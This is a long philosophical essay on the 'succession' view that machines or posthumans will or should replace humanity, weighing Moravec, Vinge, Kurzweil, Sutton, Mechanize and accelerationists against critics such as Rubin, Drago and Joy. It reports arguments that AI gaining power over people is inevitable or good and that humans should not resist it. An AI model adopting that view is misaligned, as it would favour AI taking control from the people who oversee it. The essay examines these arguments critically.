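The engineer has assumed that the end of the human race would be a disaster. Some people who build these machines disagree. They hold the succession view, that machines or posthumans will take humanity's place, and perhaps should. If they are right that this should happen, she needs no excuse for helping, because the result would be good.

The claim that posthuman successors will succeed humanity needs different evidence from the claim that they should. A doctor can be certain that a patient will die without thinking it good, and a pacifist can want world peace without expecting it. Writers on succession often argue for both claims within a few pages, which makes it easy to take their evidence for one as support for the other.

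### Forecasts and hopes

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computing the human retina does and scaled that up to about ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain. The price of computing had been falling for most of a century, so he extended the trend and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a cheap personal computer to match it by 2030. After that, he thought, the machines would support us for a while and then go their own way, like grown children, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

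Moravec thought competition would prevent anyone from stopping this. If the United States alone gave up technological development, he argued, other countries would defeat it or outgrow it, and the ideals behind its decision would no longer matter to the world. His argument is much like Ellul's account of technicians, but applied to countries. Moravec thought it very unlikely that everybody would give up development together. He also thought that doing so would be fatal in the long run, because a plague or asteroid would eventually strike a species that had stopped inventing. So his forecast depends on people failing to agree. His claim that agreement would be a mistake is a separate argument about risk, and people could address that risk by agreeing to give up only some inventions.

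Moravec's forecast was cheerful because of a theory of personal identity. Charles Rubin's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) quotes it: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." On this theory, every human body could die without any person dying, as long as machines ran the same minds. But Moravec admits that a mind competing with newer minds would have to replace itself bit by bit, until its old memories lay at best in "a dusty archive". By then the pattern would be gone too. A reader who accepts the theory can therefore look forward to a longer life, but has no added reason to be glad about whatever comes after it.

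Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made a gloomier forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress could stall before closing the gap. But he thought that if it could happen, it would, even if every government in the world were terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

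Vinge thought a posthuman world could be "pretty bad", and that extinction might not be the scariest possibility, considering how people treat animals. After arguing that nobody can prevent the Singularity, he wrote, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He thought people are free to establish the initial conditions, some of which are less dangerous to them than others. He wrote that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things." Busman also spoke of an avalanche, to show that each greedy customer had added only a pebble, while Vinge uses it to remind his readers that somebody sets it off.

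The two halves of his position are consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is certain to arrive, but that it has a 60% chance of treating people well if its builders prepare carefully and a 30% chance if they race. By the formal test, only its arrival is fated, not how it treats people. An engineer who believed this could not justify careless work by saying that superintelligence was coming anyway.

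Vinge's reasons are less consistent with one another. He also argued that rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. If competition defeats every law and safety rule, it should also defeat a careful choice of initial conditions, which takes time and money. If competitors can spare enough for that care, they may also be able to accept a delay or a treaty. Vinge suggested putting more work into extending people's powers, through better interfaces and teams of humans and computers. He thought this was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a mind from nothing, so competitors might accept it. But he admitted that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

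The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks humans will themselves become the posthuman successors. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045, with people merging with their machines along the way. Rubin, in *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, quotes him as calling it "our destiny" to become part of a "vast intelligence". Kurzweil's evidence is a set of curves showing computing getting cheaper at an accelerating rate. He welcomes this destiny because he believes evolution moves towards more knowledge, beauty, creativity and love.

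The curves record what engineers and investors decided to do. For years the chip industry published a road map of the improvements it expected, and companies spent billions keeping up with it, much as French firms once invested to match planners' projections for the economy. Such a forecast can be very reliable, but the people who spend the money are still responsible for their choices. A long trend in evolution also doesn't show that whatever comes next will be good, since evolution has produced parasites such as the tapeworm.

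The physicist Frank Tipler's paper "Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity" (2012) argues that the known laws of physics guarantee the Singularity. In his wider theory, those laws require life to survive until the end of the universe, which biological life could not do. He also holds that science and rationality contain an ethical system that would keep intelligent machines from destroying humanity. Few cosmologists accept the theory behind the first argument. Even if it were true, it would guarantee only that some form of life survived, which could happen even if everyone now alive died next year. His case that humanity would be safe therefore depends entirely on the second argument, for which he would have to show that a highly intelligent mind can't be cruel.

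### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, and he is probably the most eminent scientist now defending the succession view. In an interview that September with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called succession to machines or augmented humans inevitable, on four grounds:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
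2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The second and third steps look stronger every year. The first is true, but governments have sometimes agreed to give up a particular weapon while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The fourth sounds like a law of nature, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports Sutton describing a "natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents". Among humans, power does not reliably flow this way, since few presidents are the cleverest people in their countries. Machines might be different, but at first they would get most of their resources from people who chose to hand them over.

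The words "over time" matter as well. Suppose that each year there is a constant chance p that somebody builds a machine that takes over. The chance of its happening within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is. If p is 2%, the chance within a century is 87%. If restraint cuts p to 0.2%, the chance falls to 18%. Succession is inevitable over time in both cases, but most parents would care a great deal which of the two their children had to live through.

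Sutton told Patel that the possibilities included good and bad outcomes, so he does not think that inevitability settles whether an outcome is good. He is less careful in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, where he suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". Chrysippus might have agreed. According to Epictetus, he said that if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would set out to be ill. But Chrysippus believed that a wise providence had arranged the world. Without some such belief, the fact that something is coming is a reason to prepare for it, but whether to embrace it depends on its merits.

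Sutton does have a view about its merits. He told Patel that if people stop being "human-centric" and take "the point of view of the universe", they will see a great transition from things that replicate, such as plants and people, to things that somebody designs and understands. In his account, dust made stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports him saying that making such machines is part of humanity's role in the universe. The phrase "the point of view of the universe" comes from Henry Sidgwick, who used it to say that one individual's good matters no more than another's. From that point of view, 8 billion people still count. Sutton's version seems to leave them out, and it is hard to see for whom the new stage would be better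 than the last.

Patel accepted all four steps but did not share Sutton's attitude toward them. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would feel comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over nation states or atom bombs, and that humanity's record is not very good. He thought people should work on their own goals and families, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go their way. The title of another interview, Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, expresses the same idea about human influence.

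This might console a nurse or a bus driver, but it fits Sutton less well. In July 2026 he left the company Keen to start his own laboratory, where he plans to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). That gives him more say than most people about what comes next, so others can fairly ask him to defend his part in it.

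Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is a good principle, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes his proposal that humans should not resist the rise of AI, and the two are in tension. In Frankfurt's example, Jones willingly does what he could not have avoided, so an inevitable change can be voluntary for those who want it. For everyone else, Sutton's principle seems to require asking them first.

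Other people in the industry accept the forecast without celebrating it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI laboratory who expected a machine to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but that "we cannot stop at this point". The words "at this point" imply that stopping was possible earlier, and his laboratory is one of those that continued.

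Elon Musk, by contrast, has celebrated without making a forecast. In an October 2026 post that Torres (2026) quotes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people.

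### Giving something up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in 1998 and came away alarmed. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, he treated the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec as descriptions of what would happen if nobody intervened. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics frightened him more than nuclear weapons did, because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He realised that his software might help to build machines that replaced humans, and wrote that this made him very uncomfortable.

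Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons later reinforced that decision. He thought relinquishment would require inspections, and that scientists and engineers would have to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He did not think it was too late to change course, but he thought people had hardly begun to try.

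The precedent of biological weapons is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972 and secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for years afterwards, much as Moravec or Vinge would have predicted. But the United States still gave up its own programme and does not seem to have been weaker for it. A machine expected to bring wealth and military victory would be harder to give up, because germ weapons were never expected to bring much of either.

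Kurzweil answered that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop such research altogether, though he accepted narrower bans, for instance on tiny self-copying machines that could survive in the wild. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, notes that Kurzweil and Joy co-wrote an editorial in 2005 against the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Anyone who thinks some knowledge is too dangerous to publish has accepted a little relinquishment, and can't also maintain that competition makes all relinquishment pointless. Rubin adds that although nuclear non-proliferation has partly failed, nobody has concluded that governments should publish bomb plans online.

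### Necessary and desirable

In his 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, Rubin called Moravec, Kurzweil and their allies "extinctionists" and accused them of presenting the end of humanity as necessary and desirable. Rubin (2006) wrote in *The Rhetoric of Extinction* that readers are "promised something better" and "told that resistance is probably futile".

A writer who claims that posthuman successors are both inevitable and desirable can use each claim to avoid defending the other. The writer can tell someone who asks why the result is worth choosing that it will come anyway, and tell someone who doubts it will come that nobody could turn down health, happiness and a much longer life. Domin did both in *R.U.R.* This criticism fits Kurzweil and Tipler well and Sutton in part, but not Vinge, who thought the Singularity might be unstoppable and terrible.

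*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that because the risks of AI are painful to think about, people are drawn to ideologies in which the replacement of humanity is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may be true of many believers, but, like Weizenbaum's remark about tranquillisers, it cannot show that their beliefs are false.

Rubin noticed another slide, from treatment to enhancement, in the four books he reviewed in 2006. They begin with helping sick and disabled people, which everyone supports, then discuss using the same techniques to improve healthy people. But starting with illness assumes a norm of health. One of the four writers, Michael Chorost, is delighted that his cochlear implant lets him hear more like other people do, and doesn't complain that he can't hear the lowest notes of whales. Rubin argues that if a norm justifies the implant, it might also justify refusing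 enhancements that exceed the norm.

He also doubts that anyone knows how good posthuman life would be. Advocates describe it as both unimaginably different from ours and wonderful. Rubin compares us to the lemur that is a distant ancestor of human beings, which could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified to find itself living one. In 2008 he concluded that loyalty to a good nobody can understand is a kind of faith. He also asks whom these writers mean when they say that "we" will become software, and whether they have a Chinese peasant in mind. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, similarly complains that many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by machines still want posthumans to take over, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

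The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote much of the transhumanist movement's public case, had already answered part of this. As Rubin reports, Bostrom argued that many enhancements would leave a person's identity intact, and that posthumans might value things people already value but only partly understand. He thought that exploring a little at a time might be the only way to find out. Rubin replied that competition would push people past any moderate stopping point. This reply is odd because Rubin had just denied that the logic of an arms race makes restraint impossible.

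The historian Nathaniel Comfort shares Rubin's unease but finds his remedy, modesty, too subjective to guide anyone. In *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man*, his review of Rubin's book *Eclipse of Man* (2014) for Issues in Science and Technology, Comfort asks, "Scale back to where?" and wonders whether there would have to be a "federal modesty commission". He also complains that Rubin's choice of novels and manifestos is haphazard.

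Comfort preferred an argument from humility. In 1910 Mendel's laws seemed to explain heredity completely, and people used them to justify segregation and compulsory sterilisation. Biologists have since found heredity far more complicated, and Comfort thinks anyone who tried to direct human evolution now would almost certainly make a mess of it. His argument is easier to test than Rubin's, but it could stop applying as science improves. Rubin wanted a reason for refusing that would hold even if the technology worked perfectly.

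### Does staying human need a defence?

Transhumanists reply that Rubin asks them for reasons but treats the human condition as needing none. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) points out that evolution is not directed at anyone's happiness. Natural selection hardly acts on people after they have finished having children, so their bodies and minds decline for decades. People can dislike this without hating humanity. Blackford finds nothing in reason or morality that requires people to stay human.

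Bostrom and Toby Ord turned this reply into a test in 2006. If someone objects to raising human intelligence, they ask her whether it would be better to lower it. If she objects to that too, she must think the present level is close to the best possible, and she needs to explain how it got there when nothing was steering it there. If she can't, she is probably just attached to the way things are.

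The test is fair, and it means people are answerable for refusing too. If the engineer turns down a job that might have led to a cure, people with the disease can ask her why. But Bostrom and Ord allowed that an objector could pass by pointing to the risks and drawbacks of the change itself, and these are most of what worries an objector to superintelligence. The test also works best for something that can go up or down, such as memory or lifespan. It fits the replacement of humans less well, because that hasn't begun and so can't be reduced.

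Blackford is sympathetic to enhancement but not to the idea that humanity has a cosmic mission. He discusses *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), in which Ted Chu argues that humanity should create a new kind of being to carry evolution forward across the universe. Chu thinks people have to bring this about, since "Destiny is written concurrently with the event, not prior to it." Blackford asks why they should, if the goal serves nothing they already value and would leave no place for them. He finds no answer in the book, and he doubts that a goal could have authority over people regardless of what they care about.

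### Judging strangers

The bioethicist Søren Holm asked in "Evaluating the Posthuman Future" (2016) how anyone could evaluate a posthuman future. It is hard to know which values to use. People could apply their own, but these might be badly out of place among posthumans. Or they could try to apply posthuman values, which nobody knows yet and which people may acquire only after the decision.

Ordinary life has smaller versions of this problem. Someone who becomes a parent or a soldier comes to judge things differently, including the choice itself. Blackford thinks people cope because they can watch others who have already made the same choice, and because their present values include some openness to change. With radical enhancement, there is no one to watch who has already been through it. He concludes that people can only judge by the values they have now, so they should go in small steps,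 with pauses to take stock. This is sensible advice about drugs and implants, but it is harder to follow with a machine that might not let people pause.

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), David Roden defines posthumans as descendants of ours that technology has enabled to live outside the human network of interdependent people, tools, farm animals and institutions. A brilliant machine that still works for people is therefore not posthuman. Roden sees no guarantee that minds outside the network would be enough like ours for us to interpret them, so he thinks nobody can say beforehand whether their lives would be good. He still thinks people have reason to try to find out, because such beings would come from human technology. People could find out only by making posthumans or becoming them, so he concludes that anyone who takes the question seriously has a reason to experiment.

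This might satisfy a curious person, but it comes too late to justify the experiment to others. A posthuman in Roden's sense has already escaped from human systems, so nobody could stop the experiment if it went badly, and the experiment would endanger people who never wanted to know the answer. The engineer could hardly justify building the machine to them by saying she wanted to find out whether building it was right. Roden's argument is also a problem for anyone who is already proud of these successors, because if nobody can evaluate them in advance, nobody can know that they will be an improvement.

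The Canadian novelist R. Scott Bakker, who also writes philosophy, thinks the difficulty lies in moral thinking itself. He regards moral judgement as a set of short cuts that evolved among people with very similar minds, and that people use without checking that the similarity holds. The short cuts fail once people begin to alter their minds, an idea he dramatised in the story "Crash Space" (2015). This might happen with an apology. A victim usually takes an offender's remorse as some sign that he will not do it again. If he can switch remorse on before they meet and off when he leaves, she can't infer from it how he will behave.

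Bakker thinks the practice of asking for reasons might not survive the changes that people most need reasons for. He may be exaggerating, since courts have learned to deal with companies and the insane, neither of which has quite the kind of mind that moral judgement evolved to handle. But if he is right, the people who make decisions before minds change are among the last whom others can question in the familiar way. This does not excuse them, and it gives everyone else a reason to start questioning them soon.

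### Who is owed the reasons

The most obvious people to ask are those alive now. They are the people machines would kill or control if they replaced humanity soon. Living people are also the only ones who can reject a bad reason when they hear it.

It is harder to say what anyone owes people who do not exist yet. Parfit called the main difficulty the non-identity problem. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, someone else would have been born. A race to build superintelligence would change where people work and whom they meet, so after two centuries hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. Suppose the race leaves the people of 2226 ruled by machines, with lives barely worth living. If the builders had been careful, an equal number of different people would have lived very well. The people who do exist can't complain that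 the race made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for somebody, the builders have not wronged them.

Parfit thought this conclusion was absurd. He suggested that when the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. This handles the example, but he never found a principle that satisfied him for cases where the numbers differ, as they surely would if machines replaced us. Trillions of machine minds might replace 8 billion people, or only one might, and nobody has worked out how to count a mind that can copy itself.

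Rahul Kumar, who builds on Scanlon's theory, thinks a person can be wronged without being worse off. A company that buries poison carelessly wrongs whoever comes to live above it, even if the company's own housing project is the reason their parents met. They can object to the company's indifference to anyone who might live there. Similarly, somebody born in 2226 could ask why the builders took so little care over whoever would have to live with their machines, and telling her she would not otherwise have existed would not answer her question.

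If machine successors can suffer, or can care how their lives go, they could ask their makers why they were made as they were, just as a child can ask her parents. Patel suggested to Sutton that people should treat AI rather as good parents treat a child, without planning its career but trying to bring it up to be honest. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but he said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

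But the successors' approval could not show that replacing humanity had been right. Parents have only limited influence over what their children come to value, whereas the designers of a mind might be able to build in gratitude. The novelist Douglas Adams imagined an animal bred to want to be eaten, which recommends its own shoulder to diners, but its enthusiasm doesn't settle whether breeding it was a good idea.

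A machine that nobody builds is not deprived of anything. Duties to successors may therefore govern how people make them without giving people any reason to make them. An engineer might sincerely believe that her machine would lead a richer life than her neighbours do, but they could still ask why that gives them a reason to make room for it.

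## Can a society refuse a technology? The dispute from 2009 to 2026

If the engineer's neighbours do not want to accommodate the machine, they need to know whether anyone could stop it. The recruiter has told the engineer only that someone else would take the job if she refused. Since 2009, several writers have defended the much larger claim that all the world's societies together could not permanently refuse a technology this useful.

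### Bostrom's conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He called this the technological completion conjecture. It concerns what people will be able to do, not which machines they will use.

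The underlying idea is that a capability can usually be reached in more than one way. If a government stops funding one line of research, the result may take longer to arrive. But research elsewhere keeps improving instruments and general understanding, until somebody gets there by another route or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom points out that distant events are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. For example, people may know where a traveller will be five hours into her journey without knowing where she will be after one.

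On Bostrom's view, a society that banned AI but carried on with physics, chip-making and neuroscience would only postpone AI, because development would not have ceased. To prevent AI permanently, it would have to give up nearly all research or lose it in a catastrophe.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to reach. Or people might continue research in general but never develop a particular technology, even though they could. A permanent refusal would be a case of the second kind, so the conjecture implies that no such refusal will last.

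Whether it could last depends on how the danger changes over time. If p₁ is the chance that somebody builds the technology in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if nobody has built it yet, and so on, the chance that nobody ever builds it is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If the yearly chance stays the same, this product shrinks towards zero, which is why Sutton could say that succession is inevitable over time. But if the chance starts at 2% and falls by a twentieth of its value every year, because inspectors get better at their work and people lose interest, the product settles at about 0.67. The chance that anyone ever builds the technology is then only about one in three. Bostrom would expect the yearly chance to rise, since the neglected route keeps getting easier. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions can improve faster than the technology gets easier to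 build, which logical argument can't settle.

Bostrom writes that even if the conjecture is true, the results will depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and customs, the choices of individuals and institutions, and luck. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

### Competition as a motor

The conjecture doesn't explain why people would go on wanting every capability. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He complained that scholars mostly used the term to dismiss each other's claims, and thought that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. A historian who studies one factory for ten years will find people bargaining and changing their minds, while one who compares societies over several centuries is more likely to find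 that societies with better ways of farming and fighting have conquered, absorbed or outgrown the others. Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

How strongly it works depends on the size of the advantage. Take two countries with equal economies, one of which adopts a technology that raises its growth from 1% to 3% a year. After a century its economy is

(1.03 / 1.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7

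times as large as the other's, and could pay for a much larger army. If the technology adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, the gap after a century is about 10%, and the reluctant country can safely ignore it.

Historians who dislike determinism often say that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes a version of this from the military historian Alex Roland, in which people act both when they invent something and when they adopt it. Dafoe accepts the metaphor, but he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that military and economic competition "forces us through". Once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

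This fits the history of firearms in Japan fairly well. The Tokugawa shoguns kept guns under tight control for about 250 years, while Japan had little contact with foreign armies. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan had a modern army.

The mechanism is a better excuse for latecomers, though, than for leaders, who have nobody ahead of them. A Japanese minister in the 1870s could truthfully say that other countries had left him little choice. A company with the most advanced AI in the world can use the excuse only if a rival would soon overtake it, and others can fairly ask it to show that. Dafoe didn't offer his theory as an excuse. He thinks people who want to shape history need a realistic idea of what is possible, so that they can put their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

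### Mechanize's case

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, drew a more sweeping conclusion in *The future of AI is already written*. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

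They first argue that people do not choose the order in which technologies are discovered. Nobody could make a telescope until somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the necessary inventions exist, the next one usually follows quickly, and often more than one person makes it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

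These stories show that the inventions did not depend on any one inventor. If ten teams each have a 30% chance of inventing something within five years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If one team gives up, the chance is still 96%. But if a law reduced every team's chance to 3%, it would fall to 26%. Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that one person's refusal will change little, but it is poor evidence of what would happen if everyone faced the same restriction. Hall and Héroult, for example, both lived in countries where cheap aluminium was in demand and inventors could patent ways to make it.

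When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had lived apart from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and his colleagues infer from these similarities that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution.

They include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Luke Drago, who runs a company called Workshop Labs, replied later that October in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, although the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas, which they loaded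 with packs.

The history of the wheel partly supports each side. Mexicans invented it without help from across the Atlantic, as Mechanize's founders would expect. But they didn't use it for transport for many centuries, so a society can have an invention without adopting its main use. Weaving is harder for Mechanize to explain, because it shows that inventions don't always come quickly once they are possible. People had woven cloth for about five thousand years before John Kay introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, though it required no materials that earlier weavers lacked.

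### Weapons, presses and cleaning robots

On whether technology can be controlled, Barnett and his colleagues accept that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they think this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because these have no close substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They add three cases in which restrictions failed. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism from spreading. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

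The monarchs were trying to control what printers published and were happy to use presses themselves, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a society can refuse a machine. The other two examples are better, because in both a government tried to keep an existing, useful technique to itself and the technique spread.

Barnett and his colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable. Their example is cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner helps, but somebody still has to push it. A robot that needs no help removes that limit, and a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They apply the same reasoning to almost any job and conclude that companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved will fall behind.

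Drago thinks tools that help people might stay competitive for longer than this. He proposes AI models that each work for one person and learn what that person knows, cheap models that small businesses can run, and superhuman systems confined to narrow subjects such as biology. He also expects people threatened by automation to pay a lot for anything that keeps them employable. Some of his evidence is out of date. He relied on forecasts that AI agents in 2025 would be "stumbling" at best, but by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His proposals could still succeed, but the argument from cleaning robots looks stronger than it did when he answered it.

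Drago is more persuasive about energy. Renewable power was once too expensive to compete, and governments subsidized it for decades because they wanted a cleaner substitute for coal. Mechanize's founders treat it as luck when a technology has a substitute, but people made this one on purpose. Drago overstates the result when he says renewables produce close to half of the world's electricity. They account for nearly half of generating capacity but produced only about a third of the electricity in 2024, when the world still burned a record amount of coal.

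Drago also complains that Mechanize narrows its claim when challenged. It first says that all technologies appear almost by themselves once they are possible, and later that only those with quick and overwhelming advantages are unstoppable. If people give up a technology, Mechanize's founders can always say that its advantages can't have been overwhelming. This would make the theory unfalsifiable unless they say beforehand which technologies qualify. The founders apply the same standard to others in their later essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they object that a prominent theory of AI catastrophe makes claims about future superintelligence but no testable predictions about the systems that come before it. Their own theory does include one prediction that can be checked against history, which is that nobody will hold back for long from something that offers great wealth or military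 power.

### Land and the accelerationists

Some writers have gone further and doubted that there is anyone who could refuse. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land, then at the University of Warwick, described capitalism and artificial intelligence as a single process that uses human beings to build itself. "Machinic Desire" (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Land's best-known sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", comes from "Meltdown" (1994).

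Without the imagery, this is a claim about feedback: whatever increases production earns profits, the profits pay for better machines, and those machines increase production again, in a loop that keeps speeding up, so political decisions always come too late. Such a loop may well exist, but it depends on people deciding what to do with their profits, and each time they could decide differently. Nothing can invade from the future, because later events do not cause earlier ones, though people's expectations of the future can affect what they do now.

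Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, turned similar ideas into an optimistic programme. Its most prominent founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and his allies argue that thermodynamics favours whatever captures and uses more energy, so civilisations tend to become larger and more intelligent. They think people should help this along and should not care whether the resulting minds are biological. But the laws of thermodynamics are just as compatible with a planet without computers, and even if physics did favour growth, that would not make growth good.

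The investor Marc Andreessen took up Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. He also wrote that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". This can be murder only if people are able to slow AI down. If he is right, the people who set the pace of AI bear a great deal of responsibility, whether they speed it up or slow it down.

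In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish strong believers in a transformed future, who think it certain, from weak believers, who think it likely. They put Kurzweil in the first group, along with Sam Altman, who in 2021 called the future that technology would bring "unstoppable". Bostrom belongs to the second, because he says posthumanity depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, neither of which anyone can guarantee. The difference matters to the engineer because, if the transformed future is only likely, somebody's decisions could make it less likely.

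### From inevitable to blameless

Drago named his essay after John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born which of them he will save. Technocalvinism is his term for the idea that nobody controls the development of technology, "leaving you blameless for your actions". He thinks it attracts people because it can justify almost anything, and because the comfort of being blameless is more welcome when the harm is large. He replies that people remain responsible whatever their incentives, and compares "the incentives made me do it" with the excuse of following orders.

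In their essay, Mechanize's founders call the choice between automating jobs and assisting workers a false one. They never say that they are blameless, but people may draw that conclusion, and a reader who works for them could easily take comfort in it. Drago is right that it doesn't follow. A person who joins a firing squad may know that the prisoner will die whether or not he fires, but others can still ask why he volunteered.

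Another of Drago's objections is weaker. He says that people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it, noting that Calvin preached, Marx wrote a manifesto and Mechanize is hiring. Chrysippus could have answered that the recruiting could be co-fated with the automation. Mechanize also says openly that it wants automation sooner, which is a good reason to hire people.

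The decisions of two Soviet officers count against the view that choices make no difference to history. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to surface. According to one of the men on board, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

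Nobody can be sure that a nuclear war would have followed if either man had acted differently, since Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Neither man prevented an invention or removed any missiles, so Mechanize could say that they affected the use of a technology and not its arrival. But a large nuclear war might have stopped research for a very long time. Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues, and in 1962 and 1983 that may have depended partly on two people's judgement.

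A reader can also accept most of the determinism and still reject the conclusion Mechanize draws from it. *Water Above the Ocean* is a reply by a self-described technodeterminist who thinks, for instance, that it matters to a society whether it grows rice or wheat. He responds to the stream metaphor by pointing out that a lot of the world's water is not in the sea. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been ice for over a million years. The Amish still live without much of modern technology, though inside a country whose army protects them. He also thinks that even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, whereas the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. He concludes that people who speed AI up should argue that the added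 risk is worth taking, rather than present themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

### Expecting a race

Merton, whom Mechanize's founders quote on multiple discoveries, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". Jedlička recalls his example of a sound bank that fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks writers on AI risk often make a related mistake by assuming that societies will keep reacting to AI as they do now. He values technological determinism for drawing attention to hard physical limits, but he expects people to organise against AI as well as for it.

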